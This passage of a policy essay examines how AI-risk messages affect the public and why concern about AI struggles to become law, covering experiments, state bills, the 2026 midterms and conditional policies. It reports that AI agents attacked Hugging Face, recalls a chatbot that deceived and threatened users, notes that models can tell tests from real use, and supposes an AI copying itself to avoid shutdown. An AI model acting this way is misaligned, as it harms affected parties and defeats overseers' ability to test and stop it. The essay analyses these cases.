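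Admitting gaps in knowledge can even increase trust. In the same analysis, it raised credibility slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which students read news articles about cancer research. They found the lead scientist more trustworthy when that scientist pointed out the study's limitations.

Explaining the science may also help audiences make sense of disagreement. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an experiment in which news stories that quoted disagreeing experts made climate science seem less certain, while stories that put the findings in context made it seem more certain. A journalist covering AI could explain that some experts give higher estimates of the danger partly because they expect AI to improve faster. Readers might then be less likely to assume that the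 experts are guessing.

### Headlines about extinction and everyday harm

Experiments on AI risk messages have mostly compared different dangers instead of different levels of expert agreement. They were motivated partly by the worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. They showed participants five headlines with short introductions, about either extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI. A control group saw no headlines. People then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and serious those outcomes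 were.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline significant difference that disappeared in the third experiment. People thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

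These experiments had large samples and a control group, but they measured people's first reactions to a few headlines. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about a petition and AI policy. Their published results focus on risk ratings, so they don't show whether the headlines changed support for restriction.

Institutions could become distracted even if individuals don't, because a funder can't spend the same grant on both extinction risk and bias, while a person can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, arguing that the findings count against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

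### Asking people which message would move them

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which dangers would motivate people to act. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, and all four want to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation. In October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

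Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four random messages each time. This method forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they could call every message important. Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children second, and existential risk last. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk ranked fourth.

The ranking is relative, so it doesn't show whether any of the messages would change someone's mind. If the jobs messages would persuade 12 percent of people to write to their representative and the extinction messages would persuade 10 percent, the extinction messages could rank last despite being nearly as effective. It's also possible that none of the messages would persuade anyone. The test had no control group, didn't measure opinion before and after, and didn't record whether anyone later signed a petition or contacted a politician.

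Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. A better message about extinction might likewise have improved that theme's position. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also describe a catastrophe, did moderately well, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

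Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the extinction messages did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to unfamiliar dangers. Their test can't distinguish between these explanations. Participants might also have ranked the messages last because they had considered extinction and thought it unlikely.

### How a real incident compares with a warning

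A real accident might make extinction more believable to people who find it too abstract. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) provides some evidence for this. In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to a message to show how they feel about each part. Engagious held separate sessions for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in July and August 2026.

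In the first round, the message cited warnings from Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as reasons to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the change had a "sizable persuasive effect".

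However, Engagious changed other parts of the script along with the story of the attack. It dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, added one that AI dehumanises them, and acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. News coverage between the rounds may also have affected opinion. Without a control group that heard the old message in August, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the attack story. Engagious published no scores or participant numbers and did not say who had paid for the work. It was also looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, and it said itself that the opposing script contained many weak arguments.

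In the first round, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for crises. Conservatives were more willing to accept these specific measures than "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that US rules would do nothing to restrain China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. If these reactions are typical, a message that changes people's estimate of the danger might have little effect on their support for modest rules. It could have more effect on support for a moratorium, which was not among the six policies.

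### An evening with a worried expert

A headline takes a few seconds to read, so it may have less effect than a longer argument. In March 2026, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The event lasted about an hour and included a conversation in which the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares reported how the audience's views changed.

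About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and the other 54 stayed in the same band. Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale.

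Newcomers to the subject changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered theirs and none raised them. In the adversarial collaboration, sceptics who already knew the subject hardly changed their views after weeks of debate. Both results suggest that arguments about AI risk shape new opinions more than they change established ones, though the groups at Harvard were very small.

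The audience was also unusual, since people who attend a talk on a book with that title are probably already interested in the danger. The median attendee put the risk at 40 to 60 percent before the talk. Half the audience did not complete both surveys, and people who disliked the talk may have been less likely to fill in the second. Others may have felt some pressure to agree, even though the survey was anonymous. Soares gave the talk, co-wrote the study, and leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence.

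Kestin and Soares had no control group and did not check whether the changes lasted. They asked whether reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, but did not ask about any particular policy. Agreement rose only from 93 to 96 percent because almost everyone agreed at the start.

### An experiment on AI disagreement

None of these tests varied how much experts disagreed. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to hear either that experts agree about the chance of an AI catastrophe or that they disagree. The closest is the experiment in Field's survey, which gave experts different readings but did not vary the level of disagreement.

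A suitable experiment would keep the average estimate the same and change only how the experts arrived at it.

| What participants hear | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| All the experts say 10 percent | 10% |
| All the experts say it is somewhere from 1 to 19 percent | 10%, taking the midpoint |
| Half the experts say 1 percent and half say 19 percent | 10% |

People who average the estimates should support a pause equally in all three groups. If people dislike unknown odds, support should be higher in the second group than in the first. If they also think disagreement shows that the experts are incompetent, support in the third group could be lower than in the second. It could instead be higher, just as insurers' prices were higher when they received conflicting advice about hurricanes.

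Researchers would also need to ask participants for their own best estimate. Someone who combined the conflicting forecasts by taking the geometric mean of the odds would get a chance of about 5 percent, and might support a pause less because the danger seemed smaller. The experiment could also vary what a pause would cost each household, to measure more than stated approval.

### Whether advocates can honestly claim a consensus

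Some advocates already claim that experts agree about AI risk. Wilson, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, refers to "widespread agreement among AI and existential risk experts" that AI is one of the most credible threats to human survival. Whether this is true depends on who counts as an expert. Many people study existential risk because they already take such threats seriously, so including them increases agreement.

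In another forum discussion, *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus*, a participant answers that no such consensus exists. The participant explains that AI risk is not yet an established field like climate science, so it is unclear who its experts are. AI researchers may be the best available choice, but they work on technical progress and have no special training in forecasting its effects on the world.

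The evidence is better for the more modest claim that experts think the risk deserves attention. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But a list of signatures doesn't show what share of experts agree. In Field's survey, more than three-quarters of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 111 people took part. An advocate could honestly report that figure with its limitations, but not present it as the AI equivalent of 97 percent.

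An expert who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1 percent and one who puts it at 10 percent can still agree on the modest claim that the subject needs more research. Critics doubt that it deserves much public discussion. *Big bang, low bar* responds to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday" and focus on present risks. Hearing that many serious scientists disagree with the editors would correct a listener who thinks they all share the editors' view.

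A true statement about expert agreement can still mislead. Consensus messages work partly because listeners treat agreement as a sign of strong evidence. Someone who hears that "experts agree AI risk deserves attention" might conclude that experts think a catastrophe is likely, and support a moratorium for that reason. An advocate who expects this and says nothing is relying on a misunderstanding. The message that 97 percent of climate scientists agree humans are warming the planet has a similar weakness, since those scientists can still disagree about how much to spend on stopping the warming.

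A more honest message would include the disagreement. An advocate could say that half of the AI researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey, conducted in December 2024, put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or more, while a quarter put it at 1 percent or less. Saying that researchers put it "between 1 and 25 percent" would be shorter, but it would make a dispute sound like a shared estimate and leave out the half of respondents whose answers fell outside that range.

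If Aklin and Urpelainen's result carries over to AI, an honest message that mentions expert dissent will persuade fewer people than one that leaves it out. But leaving it out is also risky, because opponents can easily find a well-known researcher who thinks the danger is negligible, and listeners who learn about the disagreement from an opponent may trust the advocate less. Advocates may not need to claim a consensus to win support for testing and incident reporting, since the participants in Engagious's first round supported both whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

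## Why widespread concern may not become law

If the polls are right, Congress could please most voters by requiring AI companies to test their systems and report serious incidents. By the start of December 2026 it had passed no such law. Public choice offers an explanation, which runs as follows for AI:

1. A restriction puts a large and certain cost on a few companies and spreads an uncertain benefit over everyone.
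2. The companies therefore fight the restriction harder than the public fights for it.
3. Voters reward politicians for helping after a disaster more than for preventing one.
4. A catastrophe that has never happened has no victims to campaign for a law.
5. While experts disagree about the danger, opponents can ask for delay without having to show that AI is safe.

If all this is true, governments will do less than most voters want, and do it later. A rival argument, also from public choice, is that leading companies exaggerate the danger to obtain rules that hurt their competitors, which would lead to too much regulation.

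### A few payers and many beneficiaries

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $200 million a year each, or $1 billion in total. If AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the rule is worth $20 a year to each of 250 million American adults, or $5 billion in total, so the country would gain from it. But each company could spend many millions of dollars to defeat the rule and still save money. An adult who spent an afternoon writing to Congress would hardly change the outcome, and would get the same $20 of protection without writing if the rule passed.

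The companies would pay the same amount however dangerous AI was, but the public's benefit depends on the danger. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent, the rule is worth 20 cents to each adult, or $50 million in total, far less than it costs. When experts disagree about the danger, supporters therefore can't be sure whether they would gain from the rule, while opponents know what they would lose.

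The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. The AI examples are additions to his scheme.

| | A few people benefit | Many people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A few people pay | Interest-group politics: artists and AI companies fight over copyright | Entrepreneurial politics: safety rules for a handful of AI developers |
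| Many people pay | Client politics: a tax break for data centres | Majoritarian politics: a safety agency funded from general taxes |

Wilson called one type "entrepreneurial" because passing such a law usually takes a politician, campaigner or journalist to rouse the scattered beneficiaries. Such laws are hard to pass, for the reason Olson gave, but some succeed. Ralph Nader roused the public over car safety, and in 1966 Congress passed a law that manufacturers had resisted.

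### Whether voters reward prevention

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 US counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending went mostly to people who had suffered losses, such as farmers whose crops had failed. Preparedness spending paid for measures such as flood defences and emergency planning. They followed the same counties over time, so lasting differences between counties could not explain the results.

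When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person over the three years before an election, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. The same increase in preparedness spending had no clear effect. The estimate was slightly negative, and its margin of error allows for a gain of at most about 0.1 points.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and $15 in the long run, though further projects might prevent less per dollar if the government had already chosen the best ones. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

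Voters seemed to reward only relief that went directly to individuals. They did not clearly reward relief that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris. An AI restriction that works would also benefit everyone without paying anyone directly.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't value prevention. In their national surveys, large majorities wanted more of it, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief, and favoured candidates who had pursued it. Ballot measures on disaster prevention were also as likely to pass as other measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters hear about relief because it follows a newsworthy disaster, but seldom hear about prevention. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* describes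 research in which legislators underestimated the public's interest in preparedness.

These findings are compatible with the election results, because voters can't reward a policy they haven't noticed. If the same is true of AI, a politician might win votes with a well-publicised safety law, but probably not with an inspection that quietly prevented an accident.

### Catastrophes without victims

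People who have lost homes or relatives in disasters often lead campaigns for safety laws, but a catastrophe that has never happened has no victims to campaign. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that societies neglect rare catastrophes because they have no experience to learn from. People have no examples to recall, and they become numb to very large numbers of deaths. The law also deters such disasters poorly, because nobody would be left to sue a company that caused human extinction, and the company could not pay compensation.

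Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about dangers of this kind. AI does not clearly fit this pattern, since Gruetzemacher and colleagues found voters more worried than experts. However, the study's list of dangers included familiar ones, such as terrorism, that people can easily imagine.

Elections add to the neglect. Rendall (2022) warns in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* that successive governments may fail to deal with a rare but extreme threat. If a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, a president has only a 4 percent chance of facing it during a four-year term, but the chance of it happening within a century is 63 percent.

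### Doubt as a reason to wait

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described how American tobacco companies responded to evidence that smoking causes cancer by paying for research and publicity that made the question look unsettled. They also found that a few of the scientists who helped the companies later cast doubt on acid rain and global warming.

Such a campaign can be worth the money even if it only delays a rule. In the example of the $1 billion rule, a $50 million campaign with a 10 percent chance of delaying it by a year would save the companies an expected $100 million. The companies would only have to convince legislators to wait for another study, even if legislators still believed the danger was greater than 0.1 percent.

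AI researchers disagree about the risk, with estimates ranging from near zero to near certainty, so a company that points this out is telling the truth. The tobacco companies, by contrast, disputed a conclusion that most specialists had come to accept. An AI company would be manufacturing doubt if it hid worrying results from its own tests or paid for studies designed to find no risk.

Uncertainty about AI risk helps AI companies only because American developers may generally release a model unless a law forbids it. They can therefore continue while the risks are disputed. If they needed a licence first, the same uncertainty would keep their models off the market.

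### The case that companies exaggerate the danger

The opposite charge is usually called "bootleggers and Baptists", a name the economist Bruce Yandle gave it in 1983. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day.

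In the AI version, safety campaigners are the Baptists and the leading companies are the bootleggers. If every developer had to spend $5 million a year on audits, that would be 0.01% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 10% for a start-up with revenue of $50 million. The large company might therefore welcome the rule and describe AI as more dangerous than its leaders believe it is.

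Large companies might also gain influence over the regulator, leading to regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. An AI agency could be vulnerable because it would need staff who understand the most advanced systems, and many people with that knowledge work for the companies that build them.

A danger can become exaggerated even if most people who warn of it are sincere. Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades* describes how a belief about a risk can reinforce itself. Some people adopt the belief because others appear to hold it, while people who doubt it stay quiet to avoid disapproval. Activists can start this process deliberately, and Kuran and Sunstein think the results are sometimes useful and sometimes harmful. The same pressures could also spread unjustified confidence that AI is safe.

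We can't judge how dangerous AI is from companies' motives, since a company can profit from a rule that the public needs. But companies that rely on doubt about AI's risks are likely to resist rules that bind them, while companies that exaggerate the risks are likely to support rules that cost their rivals more than themselves.

### California's veto and the laws that followed

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to prevent AI catastrophes. According to The Hill, it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required safety tests before release. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) explains that developers would also have had to be able to switch their models off and to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm.

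SB 1047 was a clear case of entrepreneurial politics, and the entrepreneur was its author, State Senator Scott Wiener. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the state assembly approved it by 41 votes to 9, while the Chamber of Commerce and other organisations urged a veto. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Their opposition and the bill's exemption for cheaper models are hard to reconcile with the idea that large companies wanted the bill in order to hurt small ones. Anthropic, however, said that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs.

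Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though he agreed in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. Smaller models might be just as dangerous, he said, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He wanted rules based on empirical evidence, and noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days.

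Evidence is much easier to provide for a known risk. Legislators can find people harmed by deepfakes, but not people killed by an AI catastrophe. Newsom could therefore accept that the danger was real and still find the case for SB 1047 too weak. In a statement published by the California State Senate, one of the bill's co-sponsors called the veto a gamble with public safety. The blogger thezvi objected in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

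Newsom also wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which is consistent with industry pressure but doesn't prove it. His complaint that the bill covered only large models was reasonable, but addressing it would have been politically difficult, because covering smaller models would have imposed costs on many more companies and drawn more opposition.

Newsom's decision in September 2025 to sign SB 53, another bill by Scott Wiener, is more informative. SB 53 too covered only very large models, a feature Newsom had criticised in the earlier bill, and it put its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But it did not require developers to be able to shut their models down or make them liable for catastrophic harm. It required them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and penalised them if they did not.

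This suggests that the burden on developers mattered more than the size of the models. Or Newsom may have changed his mind about the evidence, since an expert group he convened after the veto recommended more transparency. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which required much of what the company already did. Either sincere concern or a wish to burden less careful rivals could explain the endorsement.

New York's RAISE Act, sponsored in the state assembly by Alex Bores, had a similar history. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois has since passed its own law, SB 315. Concern about AI can therefore become law despite opposition from powerful companies, though the California and New York laws were less demanding than their original supporters wanted.

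### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an independent auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight.

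Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves.

Public-choice theory would predict an agreement like this. The president can say he has acted, while the companies avoid binding rules and keep control of the details. Voters who see the signing may not find out whether the audits were any good.

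The accord does not fit Yandle's theory well, because a start-up that has not signed it faces no new costs. But the accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If Congress codified the steps without exempting small companies, those companies would have to pay for auditors and committees that the six signatories already had.

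### AI money in the midterm elections

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on AI policy in the 2026 elections. The table's spending figures and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which appeared before two of Leading the Future's races had a declared winner.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light national rules instead of varying state laws | Stricter oversight |
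| Prominent backers | OpenAI president Greg Brockman; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The side that wants regulation spent more, which Olson's theory would not predict. It had the money to do so partly because it had a large corporate donor of its own. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, part of the network.

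These donations somewhat support the charge that companies promote regulation for their own benefit. But OpenAI's president funded the other side, so AI companies do not all have the same interest in regulation. Anthropic may expect strict rules to hurt it less than its rivals, or its leaders may be more worried about AI. We can't tell which from the donations alone.

The success rates, 85 percent for Leading the Future and 59 percent for Public First, are also a poor measure of influence. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, and most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. One of those who lost was Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. NDTV Profit puts the spending on her behalf at more than $4.1 million, while *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler,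 2026) puts it at $4.8 million. Democrats did well across the country, so she might have lost regardless of what either network did.

Bores's run for Congress in New York also shows how hard it is to tell whether money decided an election. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him in the Democratic primary and he lost, but Public First spent $15 million for him. His defeat may have frightened other politicians, but it also mobilised supporters of AI safety. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested.

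A donation also does not guarantee a politician's support. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed.

Voters seem to have cared about AI more than the public-choice argument assumes. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. However, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reported shortly before the election that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues deciding their votes.

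The mention of data centres may account for much of the difference. Forty-three cities voted to restrict them. People who live near a data centre may personally face higher electricity bills, and they have neighbours to organise with, so they are a concentrated group in Wilson's terms. The votes show that the public can defeat technology companies, but not that it would make the same effort to prevent extinction.

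Even politicians who want stricter rules will find it easier to block a law than to pass one. A federal bill needs a majority in both chambers, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats. If they all agreed, they would still need four Republican senators to reach 60. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

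The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on advanced AI, shows how hard it can be to turn concern into law. Lau and colleagues describe reports that its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to leave stricter state laws in force and require more incident reporting. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. Leading the Future, an AI super PAC, supported Obernolte in his primary, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Political groups tend to fund people who already agree with them, so this support doesn't show that the group's money determined his position.

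### Whether the Hugging Face breach changed policy

A dramatic event sometimes overcomes these obstacles. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that policy is most likely to change when people recognise a problem, someone has a solution ready and the political mood is favourable. Thomas Birkland later studied focusing events, which are sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn about at about the same time. For example, Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed a new law in August 1990.

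The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was sudden and unusual. It did limited damage but suggested that future systems could do much more. It also had an identifiable victim, which predictions of extinction lack. But it doesn't fully meet Birkland's definition, because most participants in Engagious's August sessions had not heard of it. The share of Americans who thought AI was developing too fast was also about the same in September as in February, though the figures come from different polls.

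Politicians reacted more strongly. Within two weeks, House members had proposed a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The Department of Homeland Security would hold this power, according to Sweezy (2026, *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*). In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry and called OpenAI's leadership decisions "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Democrats also demanded information (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*).

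Hawley then held a Senate hearing on 30 September, where he argued that AI developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 16 November under existing public nuisance and unfair competition laws. He called the hack one of 80 known incidents and blamed a company culture that put growth before safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

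Bonta wants the court to require monitoring and secure testing and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, probably much less than the required safeguards would cost OpenAI.

| | Before the breach | By 1 December 2026 |
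|---|---|---|
| Congress | No general safety law for advanced AI | Still none, but new inquiries, bills and a House caucus on AI safety |
| White House | A voluntary process for sharing models before release | A voluntary accord on audits and board oversight as well |
| California | A law requiring safety plans and incident reports | The same law, and a suit against OpenAI under older laws |

The breach seems to have changed what politicians discussed more than what the law required, though less than five months had passed, and the oil-spill law took 17 months. The breach probably also influenced the White House accord, in which companies promise to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

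Other developments make it hard to isolate the effect of the breach. Hawley's inquiry also cited recent warnings about existential risk. Other AI-enabled hacks and the backlash against data centres added to public concern, and the election then gave Democrats control of both chambers.

Officials can also change their views without a disaster. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 local officials in 2022 and about 500 more in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 percent, and among Republicans from 43 to 68 percent. Congress still passed no comprehensive AI law. In the survey, 52 percent of officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so they may have recognised a problem without having a solution ready.

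The Nvidia scandal of November 2026 shows more clearly why it matters to have a solution ready. It concerned the company's links to a customer accused of helping to supply China with restricted chips. Members of Congress had already drafted several bills to tighten controls on chip exports, and within weeks they were trying to attach parts of them to the annual defence bill. The leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions. After the Hugging Face breach, by contrast, members of Congress proposed shutdown powers, liability, audits and incident reporting, but did not unite behind any of them.

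## Policies that people with different risk estimates can both accept

Members of Congress might unite sooner behind a measure they could support without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. A conditional policy can make this possible because it takes effect only if the danger becomes clearer.

### A restriction that waits for a sign

The restriction discussed earlier would halve the chance of a catastrophe. If it costs $1 billion and the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the restriction breaks even when the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent. A worried person who puts the chance at 10 percent wants the restriction today, while a sceptic who puts it at 0.1 percent doesn't.

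Now suppose the sceptic and the worried person can watch for a warning sign, such as an AI system copying itself onto outside computers to avoid being shut down. Both think the sign has a 90 percent chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and a 2 percent chance if it isn't. The sign is therefore 45 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, so anyone who sees it should multiply their odds of catastrophe by 45. This raises the sceptic's estimate from 0.1 percent to about 4 percent, and the worried person's from 10 percent to about 83 percent. If the sign does not appear, the worried person's estimate falls to about 1 percent and the sceptic's to 0.01 percent.

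Both therefore accept the restriction if, and only if, the sign appears. The sign widens the gap between their estimates of the danger from about 10 percentage points to 79, but they agree on the policy because both estimates are then above 2 percent.

The table shows what each person expects to gain from each policy, assuming the restriction works as well after the sign as it would today.

| Policy | Sceptic | Worried person |
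|---|---|---|
| Never restrict | 0 | 0 |
| Restrict now | −$950 million | $4 billion |
| Restrict only if the sign appears | $24 million | $4.39 billion |

Even the worried person does better by waiting, because the sign probably won't appear, which would save the $1 billion. The sceptic gains only a little, and would rather do nothing if watching for the sign cost more than $24 million.

The sign has to be very informative. It can raise the sceptic's risk estimate above 2 percent only if it is at least 20 times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't. Its absence can lower the worried person's estimate below 2 percent only if the sign precedes at least 82 percent of catastrophes. Few of the questions that the two camps in the adversarial collaboration proposed seem to have been nearly this informative.

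More extreme estimates are harder to accommodate. The concerned camp in that project ended with a median estimate of 20 percent. Someone who started with that estimate would still put the danger at 2.5 percent if the sign failed to appear, and would still want the restriction. Someone who puts the chance at exactly zero will not change their mind whatever happens.

### When people dispute the sign, or it comes too late

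The two people in the example agree on what the sign means. Suppose instead that the sceptic thinks AI systems often copy themselves because of badly designed tests, so the sign has a 10 percent chance of appearing even if there is no danger. Seeing it would raise the sceptic's estimate only to 0.9 percent, so the sceptic would oppose the restriction.

People may not discover this disagreement until the sign has appeared and the restriction is about to cost them money, and they may lack the information to settle it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, recall that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became deceptive and threatened its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Outsiders could see the episode as an early warning or a harmless fault, and only Microsoft had the records that might have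 shown which it was.

A dangerous system might also show no warning sign. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so developers may miss dangerous capabilities before release. If the sign appeared before only half of catastrophes, the worried person would still put the risk of catastrophe at about 5 percent when no sign appeared. Passing the test would then not be a strong enough reason to go without the restriction.

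Delay can also make the restriction less effective. If the restriction would remove half of the danger today but less than about 46 percent after the sign appears, the worried person should prefer to restrict now. If it would remove only a tenth after the sign, its break-even probability would rise to 10 percent, and the sceptic would oppose it even after seeing the sign. Similarly, some groups in the early-warning experiments had contributed so little by the time the warning came that they could no longer avoid the loss.

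But if sceptics can block an immediate restriction, the worried person's choice is between a conditional restriction and none. A conditional restriction that removes only a tenth of the danger is still worth about $790 million to the worried person, provided the sceptics can be held to it.

### If-then commitments

Some AI companies have promised to strengthen their safeguards once a system has a dangerous capability. These promises are also conditional policies. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, calls them "if-then commitments" in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute. They also require the developer to delay the model until the safeguards are in place.

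Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If the model would give that person a substantial chance of success, perhaps more than 10 percent, the developer must prevent users from extracting the advice and terrorists from stealing the model. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model, or even store it.

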